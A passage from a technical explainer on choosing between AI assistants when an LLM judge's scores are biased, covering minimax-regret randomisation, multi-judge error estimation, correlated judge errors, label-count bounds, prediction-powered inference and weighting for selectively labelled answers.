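| Choose the leader with probability 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 75% |
| Always choose the leader | 0.10 | 0 | 100% |

The rule with the lowest worst-case regret is wrong more often than a coin toss when the rival is better. This keeps worst-case regret low because those mistakes cause little regret, while missing a leader that is better by 0.3 would cause a lot. A company that cares only about choosing the right option should toss the coin.

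When the scores are tied, g is 0, the best rule is a coin toss, and the worst-case regret is β. In the example of assistants A and B, the judge's average error is 0.1 for each, so the regret floor is again 0.1.

Bias can change the ranking only to the extent that it differs between options. If the judge overrates every assistant by between 0.2 and 0.3, β is 0.3, but the bias differs by at most 0.1 between any two assistants. A lead of more than 0.1 then makes the ranking certain. The formulas should therefore use this largest possible difference in place of 2β.

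### Treatment choice under ambiguity

The rule that chooses the leader 75% of the time is a special case of one in economics. Manski considers a planner who knows only a range for the mean outcome of each of two treatments, and who can give different treatments to different people. To minimise the worst-case regret, the planner should give treatment B to a fraction

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

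of the population and treatment A to everyone else, where L and U are the ends of each range. If A is the leader, U_B − L_A is 2β − g and U_A − L_B is 2β + g, so A's share is (2β + g)/(4β), exactly as above.

The company could therefore send 75% of its customers to the leader and 25% to the rival instead of making one random choice for everybody. *The 2009 Lawrence R. Klein Lecture* (Manski, 2009) argues for this kind of diversification. The largest average loss per customer is again 0.075, but the company no longer risks sending everybody to an assistant that is worse by 0.3.

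*Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) notes that laws or norms of equal treatment may prevent a planner from splitting a population. If the company must also avoid random choices, the best it can do is pick the leader, with a worst-case regret of 2β − g = 0.1.

These formulas treat g as known, but a company with few scores must also allow for sampling error. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of methods for policy choice, describes a solution that Stoye published in 2012 for normally distributed estimates. Let σ be the standard error of the estimated score difference, and suppose the true difference in outcomes is within 2β of the true difference in scores. The rule depends on how σ compares with 2β:

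- If σ is at least about 0.8 × 2β, choose the option with the higher average score.
- If σ is smaller and 2β is less than 1, add random noise to the score difference until its total standard deviation is about 0.8 × 2β, then choose the option that is ahead.
- If 2β is 1 or more, ignore the scores and toss a coin.

For β = 0.1, the threshold for σ is about 0.16, which corresponds to roughly 20 pass-or-fail scores from each assistant. With fewer scores, sampling error already makes the choice random enough. With more, the company has to add randomness deliberately, because otherwise it would rely on a precise estimate of the score difference and follow a possibly biased judge every time.

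With unlimited scores and g = 0.1, Stoye's rule chooses the leader about 73% of the time instead of 75%, because it minimises the worst regret over every possible value of g, before any scores arrive. The worst case is a tie, where even the best rule has a regret of 0.1. When g is 0.1, choosing the leader with any probability from two thirds to 1 keeps the regret at or below 0.1, so the criterion alone does not determine which probability to use.

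Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that this problem is general. When the ambiguity is severe enough, infinitely many rules minimise the worst-case regret, and all of them choose at random for at least some data. They recommend the one that randomises least often, since policymakers may find random choices hard to defend. They also show that in a broad class of such problems no rule is dominated, meaning that no rule does at least as well as another in every possible world and better in some. Even a rule that picks the option with the lower score is not dominated, so the company can't use dominance to eliminate bad rules.

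### Cheap measurements with a known maximum bias

Bandit researchers use the same kind of bound in *multi-fidelity* problems, where a learner can choose between accurate measurements and less accurate ones that use fewer resources. *Optimal Multi-Fidelity Best-Arm Identification* (2024) assumes that the algorithm is given the maximum bias of every type of measurement. Less accurate measurements can then rule out an option whose mean score is so low that even the largest possible bias would not make it the best.

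*Multi-Fidelity Multi-Armed Bandits Revisited* (2023) measures how useful a proxy score is for ruling out an inferior option. The measure is the best option's mean true outcome minus the sum of the inferior option's mean score and the maximum bias. In the world where A is best, this is 0.6 − (0.5 + 0.1) = 0 for assistant B, so the scores cannot rule B out. Labels have no bias, so the same calculation with B's mean label gives 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Proxy scores are more useful for ruling out weaker options. An assistant with a mean score of 0.3 could have a true mean of at most 0.4, so the scores alone would rule it out.

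Ao and colleagues do not assume that the judge's bias is known or bounded, so their method requires expert reviews. A company could use labels from earlier products to justify a value for β. Suppose it has measured the judge's average error on each of 20 earlier assistants, and the largest was 0.1. If the two new assistants are like random draws from the same group, the chance that at least one has an average error above 0.1 is 2/22, or about 9%.

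New assistants may not resemble the old ones, though. The experts consulted by Sigerson and colleagues made a similar point about surrogates learned from earlier experiments. The method assumes that a new experiment comes from the same pool, but decision-makers often know of ways it differs. A company that has just adopted a model with a new writing style should use a larger β than it would estimate from its records.

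### Several judges with independent errors

Several judges can provide information that one can't if their errors are independent. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a method for estimating each judge's error rates without knowing the right answers. It assumes that once we know whether an answer is good or bad, one judge's vote gives no information about another's.

Three judges who each pass or fail an answer can produce eight combinations of votes. The probabilities of these combinations supply seven independent numbers, since they must add up to 1. There are also seven unknowns, which are the success rate θ and a true-positive and a false-positive rate for each judge. We can recover θ as follows. Let V_j be 1 if judge j passes the answer and 0 otherwise, let q_j be that judge's pass rate, and let d_j be the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Independence implies

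E[(V₁ − q₁)(V₂ − q₂)] = θ(1 − θ) d₁d₂

and likewise for the other two pairs, while for all three judges

E[(V₁ − q₁)(V₂ − q₂)(V₃ − q₃)] = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ) d₁d₂d₃

If we square the triple average and divide it by the product of the three pairwise averages, the judges' error rates cancel:

(triple average)² / (product of the pairwise averages) = (1 − 2θ)² / (θ(1 − θ))

The left side depends only on the votes. Solving for θ gives two candidates that add up to 1. If every judge passes good answers more often than bad ones, the triple average is negative when θ is above ½ and positive when it is below, so its sign identifies the correct candidate.

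Suppose all three judges have the error rates from the earlier example, so each passes 50% of both assistants' answers.

| Number of judges who pass the answer | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 20.9% | 22.1% |
| Two | 30.3% | 26.7% |
| One | 26.7% | 30.3% |
| None | 22.1% | 20.9% |

The pairwise averages are 0.06 for both assistants, but the triple average is −0.006 for A and +0.006 for B. The formula then gives the correct success rates, 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, without using any labels. The method still works if the judges favour one assistant over the other.

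It succeeds because the combinations of votes have different distributions for A and B, even though each judge's scores have the same distribution for both. If each combination were as common for A as for B, the formula would return the same success rate for both assistants, and the company would again conclude that they are tied.

### Correlated errors among language models

Language models often make the same mistakes, so the independence assumption is doubtful for the judges that companies are most likely to use. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones, by a standard formula:

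effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. On one set of 1,000 items, r was 0.39, and all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

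More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared groups of judges on 400 pairs of responses with known preferences.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges (five models, two prompts each) | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 |
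| Six frontier and five open-weight judges | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 |

The three frontier judges come from different companies but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mistakes in the reference labels could explain some of this, because accurate judges will all appear wrong when the label is wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed the correlation among the open-weight judges, but such errors would matter more for judges that are wrong only 8% of the time.

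Correlated errors can reverse the ranking. In the example above, the three judges might react to the same features and so all cast the same vote on half of A's good answers and half of B's bad ones. Each judge's error rates would stay the same, and the average correlation between their errors would be 0.34, lower than Hossain and colleagues measured for the frontier judges. The formula would then give a success rate of 0.46 for A and 0.54 for B, although the true rates are 0.6 and 0.4.

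The company cannot detect the correlations between judges from these votes alone, because a model with independent judges can reproduce the combinations exactly. That model has as many unknowns as the votes have independent numbers. A fourth judge would allow a partial check, since the votes would then provide fifteen independent numbers and the model would have only nine unknowns. The company could also measure the correlations on labelled answers, as Kohli and Hossain and colleagues do, but it would need labelled answers from each assistant because the correlations may differ between assistants.

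More sophisticated ways of combining the votes have not solved the problem. Kohli found that the panel was 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been. Dawid and Skene's method and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap, even with access to the correct answers.

To work out how to divide a budget among a panel of judges, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) assume in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* that each judge is unbiased as well as independent. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, which may be a reasonable approximation after calibration. If a judge were unbiased for every option, the company would not need a panel, because that judge's average score for each option would converge to the option's mean true outcome.

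### Getting the order right

A judge that gives every assistant half the score it deserves would be badly biased but would still identify the best assistant. Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, make this idea precise for searches in chemistry, materials science and machine learning, where a model stands in for an expensive experiment. The model predicts a value for each candidate in a pool, and the researcher takes the candidate with the highest prediction.

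Ma and Zhao prove that the model's choice is within ε of the best candidate in every possible pool exactly when the model never reverses two candidates whose true values differ by more than ε. If the model reverses such a pair, it fails on the pool that contains only those two. Conversely, if the model fails on some pool, it has reversed its choice and a candidate that is better by more than ε.

Ties need separate treatment because a tied score does not rank the two candidates. If the tie-breaking rule could choose either, the pool of two is safe only when their true values are within ε of each other. So assuming that the judge preserves order in this stricter sense means assuming that A and B are nearly equal, which is false when they differ by 0.2.

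Accurate scores can still put options in the wrong order. Researchers often measure accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. Across the answers of both assistants, the judge's scores have an R² of 0.88 as predictions of the true outcomes, yet the assistants' average scores are tied. Ma and Zhao prove that a model can have an R² as close to 1 as we like and still choose the worst candidate. For example, if 1,001 candidates have true values evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and a model predicts every value correctly except that it gives the worst candidate 1.01, its R² is about 0.99, but it picks the candidate whose true value is 0. A model whose predictions for these candidates are all exactly 5 too low has an R² far below 0 but always picks the best one.

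Ma and Zhao also tested 432 fitted models on three design tasks for which they knew every candidate's true value. They compared the models' ranking by R² with their ranking by the regret of their choices. In one setting, the rank correlation was only 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.54).

A check that imitated the actual selection worked better. In each round, the researchers drew a pool of candidates, let the model choose one, and compared its true value with that of another candidate drawn at random. With 120 rounds, the check's results had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the quality of the models' choices. This approach suits a laboratory that will use the same model for many selections from similar pools, because one check covers them all. A company making one choice between two assistants would use the check only once, and Ma and Zhao prove that verifying a single close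 comparison takes as many true evaluations as settling it directly.

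## How many true outcomes must be labelled

The company can get below the error floor of ½ by having an expert label some of the answers. Labels have different distributions in the A-best and B-best worlds even when the scores do not. The number of labels the company must buy depends on how strongly a typical label supports one world over the other. The judge's scores can reduce that number, although they cannot identify the better option on their own.

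### Information from scores and from labels

When a rule evaluates an answer from option k, it sees the score and then buys the label with some probability π_k, which may depend on the question and the score. Ao and colleagues measure what the rule learns by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two worlds' distributions of what it sees. They split this divergence into two terms:

information per evaluation = (divergence of the score) + average of [π_k × (divergence of the label, given the question and the score)]

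If the scores have the same distribution in both worlds, the first term is zero and all the information comes from labels.

### The fewest labels that could be enough

In the published pair of worlds, an answer's score and author determine its true outcome exactly. Real answers are less predictable, so suppose instead that each answer either solves the customer's problem (Y = 1) or does not (Y = 0), with these success rates:

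| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with score 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Success rate when the score is 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Success rate when the score is 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mean true outcome, θ | 0.6 | 0.4 |

This is the A-best world, and swapping the columns gives the B-best world. We can find a lower bound on the number of labels in three steps.

1. Let D be the divergence of one label. The scores contribute nothing, so the total divergence between the two worlds' histories is the expected number of labels times D.
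2. Suppose the rule must be right with probability at least 1 − δ in both worlds. It then chooses A with probability at least 1 − δ in the A-best world and at most δ in the B-best world. The divergence between two such yes-or-no events is at least kl(δ, 1 − δ) = (1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ).
3. The final choice cannot separate the worlds better than the whole history does, so

expected number of labels × D ≥ kl(δ, 1 − δ)

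For δ = 0.05, the right side is 0.9 × ln 19 ≈ 2.65. To find D for a label on one of A's answers, we calculate the divergence at each score and take the average:

- For a score of 0, the success rate is 0.3 in one world and 0.1 in the other, and the divergence is 0.154.
- For a score of 1, the success rates are 0.9 and 0.7, and the divergence is 0.116.

The average is 0.135, the same as for a label on one of B's answers. The company therefore needs at least 2.65/0.135 = 19.6 labels on average, which rounds up to 20. A stricter limit on errors raises the bound slowly, to 34 labels for δ = 0.01 and 52 for δ = 0.001.

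If the company ignores the scores, each label is a success with probability 0.6 in one world and 0.4 in the other. The divergence falls to 0.081 and the bound rises to 33 labels. To show why the score matters, the next table gives the factor by which a label on one of A's answers multiplies the odds that A is best.

| Label on an answer from A | Factor if the score is known | Factor if it is ignored |
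|---|---|---|
| Accepted by the judge, success | 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 | 1.5 |
| Accepted by the judge, failure | 0.1/0.3 = 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Rejected by the judge, success | 0.3/0.1 = 3 | 1.5 |
| Rejected by the judge, failure | 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 | 0.67 |

A success among A's rejected answers is strong evidence that A is the best option. Successes among its accepted answers are common whether or not A is the best option, so they are only weak evidence. Starting from even odds, three successes among the rejected answers raise the odds for A to 27 to 1, compared with only 3.4 to 1 for three successes whose scores are unknown.

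If a company multiplies these factors as the reviews arrive and stops when the odds reach 19 to 1 either way, it will use somewhat more than 20 labels on average. Wald developed this sequential test in the 1940s.

Scoring answers that nobody will label adds cost here but no information. At the example prices of $0.20 per review and $0.01 per score, reaching the bound costs at least $4.12 if the company labels every answer it scores. If it labels a random tenth of them, the minimum is $5.89.

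### Why one label can settle the published pair

In the pair of worlds from the proof of Theorem 3.5, an accepted answer from A is worth 1.0 if A is best and 0.8 if B is best. A rejected answer is worth 0.2 or 0. No value is possible in both worlds, so a single label on any answer reveals which world is real. The divergence of a label is therefore infinite, so the lower bound above is zero.

The company still needs labels. If a rule finishes without a label, its error probabilities in the two worlds add up to 1, as before. To keep both probabilities below 5%, the rule must buy a label at least 90% of the time.

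One label is enough only because the company knows there are just two possible worlds. If A's accepted answers could have any average value, one rating of 1.0 would leave θ_A almost as uncertain as before.

### Every serious contender needs its own labels

The bound of 20 also assumes that the company knows the success rates in the first table but not which assistant has which. It could then label only A's answers, since learning A's rates would reveal B's. In practice the company does not know the possible rates, so it cannot infer B's rates from labels on A's answers.

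Suppose A is as in the table, but B's success rates are 0.846 for accepted answers and 0.355 for rejected ones, instead of 0.7 and 0.1. B's mean is then 0.6005, just above A's. Only labels on B can distinguish this world from the one in the table, where A is best, and each label contributes a divergence of about 0.12. A rule that must be right in both worlds therefore needs at least 22 labels on B, on average, when A is best. The rule also needs at least 22 labels on A, by the same argument applied to a world where A's mean is just below 0.4.

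In the alternative world that is hardest to rule out, both assistants' success rates differ from their true values. Both rates are very close to 0.8 for accepted answers and 0.2 for rejected ones, with B slightly better, so the divergence per label is only 0.032. A rule that must be right 95% of the time for every possible gap therefore needs about 82 labels in total, even when the true gap is 0.2. In Theorem 6.3, Ao and colleagues derive their lower bound on cost in the same way, using the alternative world that is hardest to rule out and the best division of scores and labels between the options.

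Ruling out a clearly worse option takes fewer labels, because the number required falls with the square of its gap from the best option. A company with ten candidates might drop seven after a few dozen reviews each and spend most of its budget on the remaining three. In some cases, such as the BANKING77 comparison, one expert answer labels every option at once.

### A design that uses the scores

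No rule can beat the bounds. If the company wants to detect a gap of 0.2, a simple design is to label n randomly chosen answers from each assistant, estimate both means and pick the assistant with the higher estimate.

The earlier identity for θ_k also holds if we multiply the score by any number β:

θ_k = β × E[F | k] + E[Y − βF | k]

The company can estimate E[F | k] from cheap scores, so only the second term needs labels. The number of labels depends on how much Y − βF varies from one answer to the next:

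Var(Y − βF) = Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, F) + β² Var(F)

For both assistants, Var(Y) = 0.24, Var(F) = 0.25 and Cov(Y, F) = 0.15. If we treat the estimates as normally distributed and the mean scores as known, the company picks the worse assistant at most 5% of the time when the gap is at least 1.645 standard errors. This requires

n = 2 × Var(Y − βF) × (1.645/0.2)²

| Quantity averaged over the labelled answers | Variance | Labels per assistant |
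|---|---|---|
| Y, the label alone | 0.24 | 33 |
| Y − F | 0.19 | 26 |
| Y − 0.6F | 0.15 | 21 |

These figures are per assistant, so the totals are 66, 52 and 42. The totals exceed the lower bounds of 33 and 20 partly because the company fixes the number of labels in advance instead of stopping once the evidence is strong. But the total of 42 is below the 82 labels needed for every possible gap, because this design limits the error to 5% only for gaps of 0.2 or more.

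The best β is Cov(Y, F)/Var(F) = 0.6, which is also the difference in success rate between accepted and rejected answers (0.9 − 0.3 for A and 0.7 − 0.1 for B). Suppose 14 of A's 21 labelled answers have a score of 1. The company knows that the judge accepts only half of A's answers, so this sample probably contains too many good ones. Subtracting 0.6 × (14/21 − 1/2) = 0.1 from the sample's success rate corrects for this.

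A score that is useless for comparing assistants can therefore still reduce the number of labels needed, if each assistant's higher-scoring answers tend to be better than its lower-scoring ones. When both assistants have the same average score and the same β, the company doesn't need to know that average, because β × E[F | k] cancels in the comparison.

The saving is a fixed proportion, and small gaps remain expensive. If the variances stay the same, the design needs these numbers of labels:

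| Gap | Per assistant, labels alone | Per assistant, with Y − 0.6F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 33 | 21 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 82 |
| 0.05 | 520 | 325 |
| 0.02 | 3,250 | 2,030 |

### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*, a name from 2023 for combining many cheap predictions with a few true outcomes. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, study how much it can save when language models judge other models. With n labelled answers and N further answers that have only scores, the best choice of β reduces the variance of the estimate to this fraction of its value with labels alone:

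1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)

Here ρ is the correlation between the score and the true outcome for the same answer. As the number of scores N grows, the fraction of labels still needed approaches 1 − ρ². In the example, ρ² = 0.375, so even unlimited scores reduce the number of labels needed by at most 37.5%.

The basic version of the method sets β to 1, which can be worse than ignoring the scores. Suppose A's success rate is 65% for accepted answers and 55% for rejected ones, and B's rates are 45% and 35%. The covariance is only 0.025, and averaging Y − F requires 60 labels per assistant instead of the 33 needed without the scores. With the best β, now 0.1, the company again needs 33. Dorner and colleagues show that the best β never increases the variance, though the company has to estimate β from its labels.

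Extra scores also cost money. If the company does not yet know the mean scores and scores ten more answers for every one it labels, it needs 22 labels per assistant. At the example prices, it pays $6.82 per assistant, more than the $6.60 for 33 labels without any scores. With only four extra scores per label, it needs 23 labels but pays $5.75. If a review costs $2, even ten extra scores per label save money, lowering the cost per assistant from $66 to about $46.

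### PROBE and an unknown correlation

The design above fixes the number of labels in advance and treats β as known. *Best-Arm Identification with Generative Proxy* (Ma, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same adjustment in an algorithm called PROBE, which keeps sampling until it can identify the best option with high confidence. Each true outcome it observes comes with a proxy score for the same case. For example, the outcome could be a lender's revenue from offering a customer a loan at some price, and the proxy score a language model's prediction of that revenue.

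PROBE assumes that each option's mean proxy score is known, since a company can query the model as often as it likes before the experiment. The proxy may be biased by different amounts for different options, and only its correlation ρ with the true outcome matters. If ρ were known, the adjustment would multiply the number of true outcomes that must be observed for each option by 1 − ρ², the same factor as in prediction-powered inference with unlimited scores.

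PROBE has to estimate the correlation from the same few observations whose number it is designed to minimise. If a small sample shows a strong correlation by chance, a naive algorithm will underestimate the remaining noise and stop too early, perhaps with the wrong option. PROBE instead calculates an upper limit on the remaining noise and assumes the noise is that large. Ma and colleagues prove that PROBE needs only a constant factor more observations than an algorithm that knows the correlation, plus a fixed number for calibration that does not depend on the gaps. The proof assumes that outcomes and scores follow a joint normal distribution, so it does not apply directly to labels that are either 0 or 1.

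PROBE's best reported result was in a replay of auto-loan pricing data, where it stopped 61% earlier than an algorithm without proxies. The reduction was smaller for proxies with weaker correlations. By the formula, a 61% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.78, and a 90% reduction would require about 0.95.

### When the judge is no better than the model it judges

Companies often want to evaluate a new model that may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge's scores then save at most half of the labels. The result has several conditions:

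- True outcomes and scores are both 0 or 1.
- The labelled answers are a random sample.
- The estimate is unbiased and does not use a model of how outcomes depend on the question.
- The judge's agreement with the true outcomes is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's success rate.

Under the last condition, ρ² is at most 0.5. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. A judge could reach that accuracy by rejecting all the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and an equal number of right ones, so that half of its rejections are false alarms. Its ρ² is then 0.44, so using its scores alongside the labels is equivalent to having at most 1.8 times as many labels.

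The limit applies to estimating one model's mean. If both options in a comparison meet the conditions, the variance of the estimated difference can't fall by more than half either. The two assistants don't meet them, because the judge is right on 80% of the answers, while A solves only 60% of the problems and B 40%. The variance could therefore fall by more than half, but with ρ² = 0.375 each label gives only as much precision as 1.6 labels without the judge.

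A judge can agree with the truth in most cases and still save no labels. For the model that is right 90% of the time, a judge that ignores the answers and passes a random 90% of them would agree with the truth in 82% of cases. But its scores have zero correlation with the truth, so it saves no labels. Its average score would be exactly right, but the company can't use that fact because it would need labels to discover it.

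Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible saving on two benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B served as judges. A true label combined with the judge's scores was worth less than two true labels alone, often much less, except when a strong judge graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The value also stayed below two labels when GPT-4 was the judge on MT-Bench. The gain rarely exceeded 50% in the earlier studies of prediction-powered evaluation that they review. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so the same limit applies to newer pairs.

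The company can exceed a factor of two if judging is much easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the limit rises to four. Having the judge give the probability of each answer instead of a verdict also helped. When Llama 3.1 405B judged this way, the factor slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, a model 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

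### Why predictions save nothing on a fixed menu

Ma and Zhao seem to contradict these results. They consider someone who must certify the best candidate on a fixed list, given a model's prediction for each one. They prove that if the candidates share no structure, the predictions cannot reduce the number of true evaluations needed.

Their related theorem about a single comparison covers any procedure that checks whether the model ranked two candidates correctly. The procedure must rarely approve a wrong ranking, with probability at most δ, and must approve a correct one at least half the time. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in a true evaluation, Δ the gap and ε the largest loss the user will tolerate. The expected number of true evaluations is then at least

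2σ²(1 − 2δ)²/(Δ + ε)²

Comparing the candidates directly takes a number of labels proportional to (σ²/Δ²) × ln(1/δ). This number and the number needed to check the model both grow with 1/Δ² when ε is small, so checking the model takes at least as many labels as ignoring it, up to constants and the logarithm. Those constants can be large. With σ² = 0.24, δ = 0.05, Δ = 0.2 and no tolerance, the bound is about 10 evaluations, compared with 66 for the fixed design that uses labels alone.

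The results differ because Ma and Zhao's model makes one prediction per candidate, whereas PROBE and prediction-powered inference use a separate score for every labelled case. In Ma and Zhao's setting, each true evaluation returns the candidate's value plus independent noise. The prediction is the same in every evaluation, so it has no correlation with the noise. In the other two settings, each case's score helps explain why its outcome was high or low.

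| What the company sees | Correlation it can use | Labels per assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The average score of each assistant, 0.5 and 0.5 | None | 33 |
| The score of each labelled answer, and the averages | 0.61 | 21 |

If the company deleted the individual scores and kept only the averages, it would move from the second row to the first. An evaluator who plans to buy labels later should therefore store the score of every answer.

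PROBE reduces the number of true outcomes needed for each contender by a constant factor, but every contender still needs some unless the correlation is perfect. Shared structure among the contenders can remove the need to label every one. Suppose four assistants combine two models with two prompts, and the company knows that the effects of model and prompt are additive. Labels on three of the combinations then determine the mean of the fourth. The company would need a reason to believe that the effects are additive, since some prompts may suit only one of the models.

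Predictions can also reduce the number of true evaluations needed when the goal is to find any good candidate instead of the best on a list. Ma and Zhao looked for neural-network designs in the top 1% of a benchmark. They had a model pick one design from 100 candidates at a time and verified only its pick, which took 25 times fewer true evaluations than testing candidates at random. With the evaluations used to train and check the model included, a search that produced 100 designs took 14 times fewer. A company that needs one acceptable prompt out of thousands could use the same approach, provided that its judge passes a similar check.

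### When the labels are proxies too

All these calculations treat the expert's rating as the true outcome. Suppose the company wants to know whether a customer's problem stays solved, but the expert can judge only whether an answer looks correct. The expert approves every answer that works, but also some that fail later. The expert misses more of these failures from B because its answers are more polished.

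| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that solve the problem | 60% | 40% |
| Failed answers that the expert approves | 25% | 50% |
| Answers approved overall | 70% | 70% |

The expert could also approve 95% of the answers that the judge accepted and 45% of those it rejected, for both assistants. The score and review together then have the same distribution for A and B, so the company cannot use them to tell the assistants apart. The label term in the decomposition is also zero, so the error floor is ½ again. Hiring more experts with the same blind spot would not help, and their agreement might give the company false confidence.

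Random mistakes are less serious. If the expert gives the wrong verdict on 10% of answers, regardless of which assistant wrote them, the gap in approval rates shrinks from 0.20 to 0.16. A company using labels alone then needs 52 labels per assistant instead of 33. A blind spot that hides half of the gap would roughly quadruple the number of labels, and one that hides more than the whole gap would make the worse assistant look like the better one.

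When the reviews tie, the company needs an outcome that differs between the assistants, such as whether customers write again about the same problem within a month. The reviews then serve as the proxy and the follow-ups as the labels. Dorner and colleagues note that their limit applies to any biased evaluator, including poorly instructed crowdworkers, so a human reviewer less accurate than the assistant would save at most half of the follow-ups. The expert in the table is more accurate than either assistant. If the company has enough reviews to know both approval rates, it needs about 18 follow-ups per assistant instead of 33, even though it could not tell from the reviews alone which assistant is better.

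## Choosing which outputs to label without biasing the comparison

So far, the company has labelled a random sample of each assistant's answers. But a manager with time for fifty reviews will usually pick answers that look important or doubtful, which the judge's scores make easy to find. Choosing answers this way can put the assistants in the wrong order, and labelling more answers chosen the same way does not correct the error.

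### How selected labels reverse a ranking

The second part of Theorem 3.5 proves this with an example. Ao and colleagues take two options whose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their proxy distributions are again identical. For option 1, the true outcome equals the score. For option 2, the true outcome is 1 if the score is 0.5 or less, and 1 minus the score otherwise. Suppose the company labels every answer that scores above 0.5 and a random 10% of the rest.

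| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true outcome, scores above 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mean true outcome, scores of 0.5 or less | 0.25 | 1 |
| Mean true outcome, all answers | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| Average of the labelled outcomes | 0.70 | 0.32 |

Of 1,000 answers from each option, the company labels 500 that scored high and about 50 that scored low. The labelled outcomes then average (500 × 0.75 + 50 × 0.25)/550 = 0.70 for option 1 and (500 × 0.25 + 50 × 1)/550 = 0.32 for option 2. Option 2 is better, but its labelled average is much lower. With more labels chosen this way, the averages converge to these wrong values.

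Option 2 is unusual because the judge gives its perfect answers the lowest scores, but the ranking can also reverse with a more ordinary judge. Suppose the judge accepts half of each assistant's answers. The first assistant's accepted answers are worth 1.0 and its rejected answers 0, while the second's are worth 0.8 and 0.4, so their means are 0.5 and 0.6. If the company labels all the accepted answers and 10% of the rejected ones, the labelled averages are 0.91 and 0.76, and the worse assistant appears better.

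The extra accepted answers raise both averages, but they raise an average more when the difference in quality between accepted and rejected answers is larger. In the original example, that difference is 0.8 for both A and B, so the same labelling rule would overstate both averages by 0.33 and leave A ahead. The company cannot count on this, because it does not know the differences in advance.

### Weighting each label by its probability

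The remedy is to give more weight to the labels that the company was less likely to buy. If it labels an answer with probability 0.1, that label stands in for ten similar answers and gets a weight of 10. Statisticians call this *inverse probability weighting*. Ao and colleagues apply it to the residuals and add the average score:

estimate of θ_k = average of F + (1/n) × sum over labelled answers of (Y − F)/π

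Here n is the number of answers scored, labelled or not, and π is the probability with which the company chose to label that answer. For 1,000 answers from option 2, the calculation is:

| Score | Answers | Labelled | Average residual | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 500 | 500 | −0.5 | 1 | −250 |
| 0.5 or less | 500 | 50 | 0.75 | 10 | 375 |

The total is 125, so the mean residual is 0.125 and option 2's estimate is 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625. Option 1's residuals are all 0, so its estimate is 0.5. Both estimates are correct, and option 2's is higher.

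### When the weights work

The correction works only if three conditions hold. First, the decision to label may depend on anything visible at the time, such as the question, the score and earlier labels, but not on the outcome. A reviewer who skips hard-to-check answers breaks this condition if those answers are wrong more often. Labelling every answer that draws a complaint is acceptable if the complaint arrives before the decision and the company records a probability of 1 for those answers.

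Second, the company must record the correct probability. If it labels 10% of option 2's low-scoring answers but records 20%, each of those labels gets a weight of 5 instead of 10. The estimate falls to 0.44, and option 1 appears better again.

Third, every answer must have a nonzero probability of being labelled. If the company never labelled low-scoring answers, option 2's estimate would be 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, however many high-scoring answers it reviewed. Ao and colleagues recommend a minimum labelling rate within each segment, such as each language or type of customer, because the overall rate can be adequate even when nobody reviews one of the segments.

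As an exception, a company that only wants to choose between the options can leave shared questions unlabelled when both options answer them identically, as in the BANKING77 comparison.

Using earlier scores to choose which option to evaluate next, known as adaptive sampling, introduces a smaller bias. Suppose the company scores one answer from an assistant with a 50% acceptance rate, and scores a second only if the first is accepted. The average score is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time, so its mean is 0.375 instead of 0.5. The mean is too low because an initial rejection ends the sampling before a later score can offset it. The revised version by Ao and colleagues therefore describes the weighted estimate as unbiased "at fixed per-arm pull counts", meaning that the number of evaluations of each option does not depend on the results. The confidence intervals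 allow for adaptive sampling because they hold for every number of evaluations at once.

### Which answers to label

Weighting removes the bias but can make the estimate noisy, because a few labels with large weights can dominate it. In Theorem 5.3, Ao and colleagues show that, for a given average labelling rate, the noise is lowest when the probability of labelling an answer is proportional to the judge's typical error on similar answers, measured as the square root of the average of (Y − F)². This resembles Jerzy Neyman's 1934 rule for surveys.

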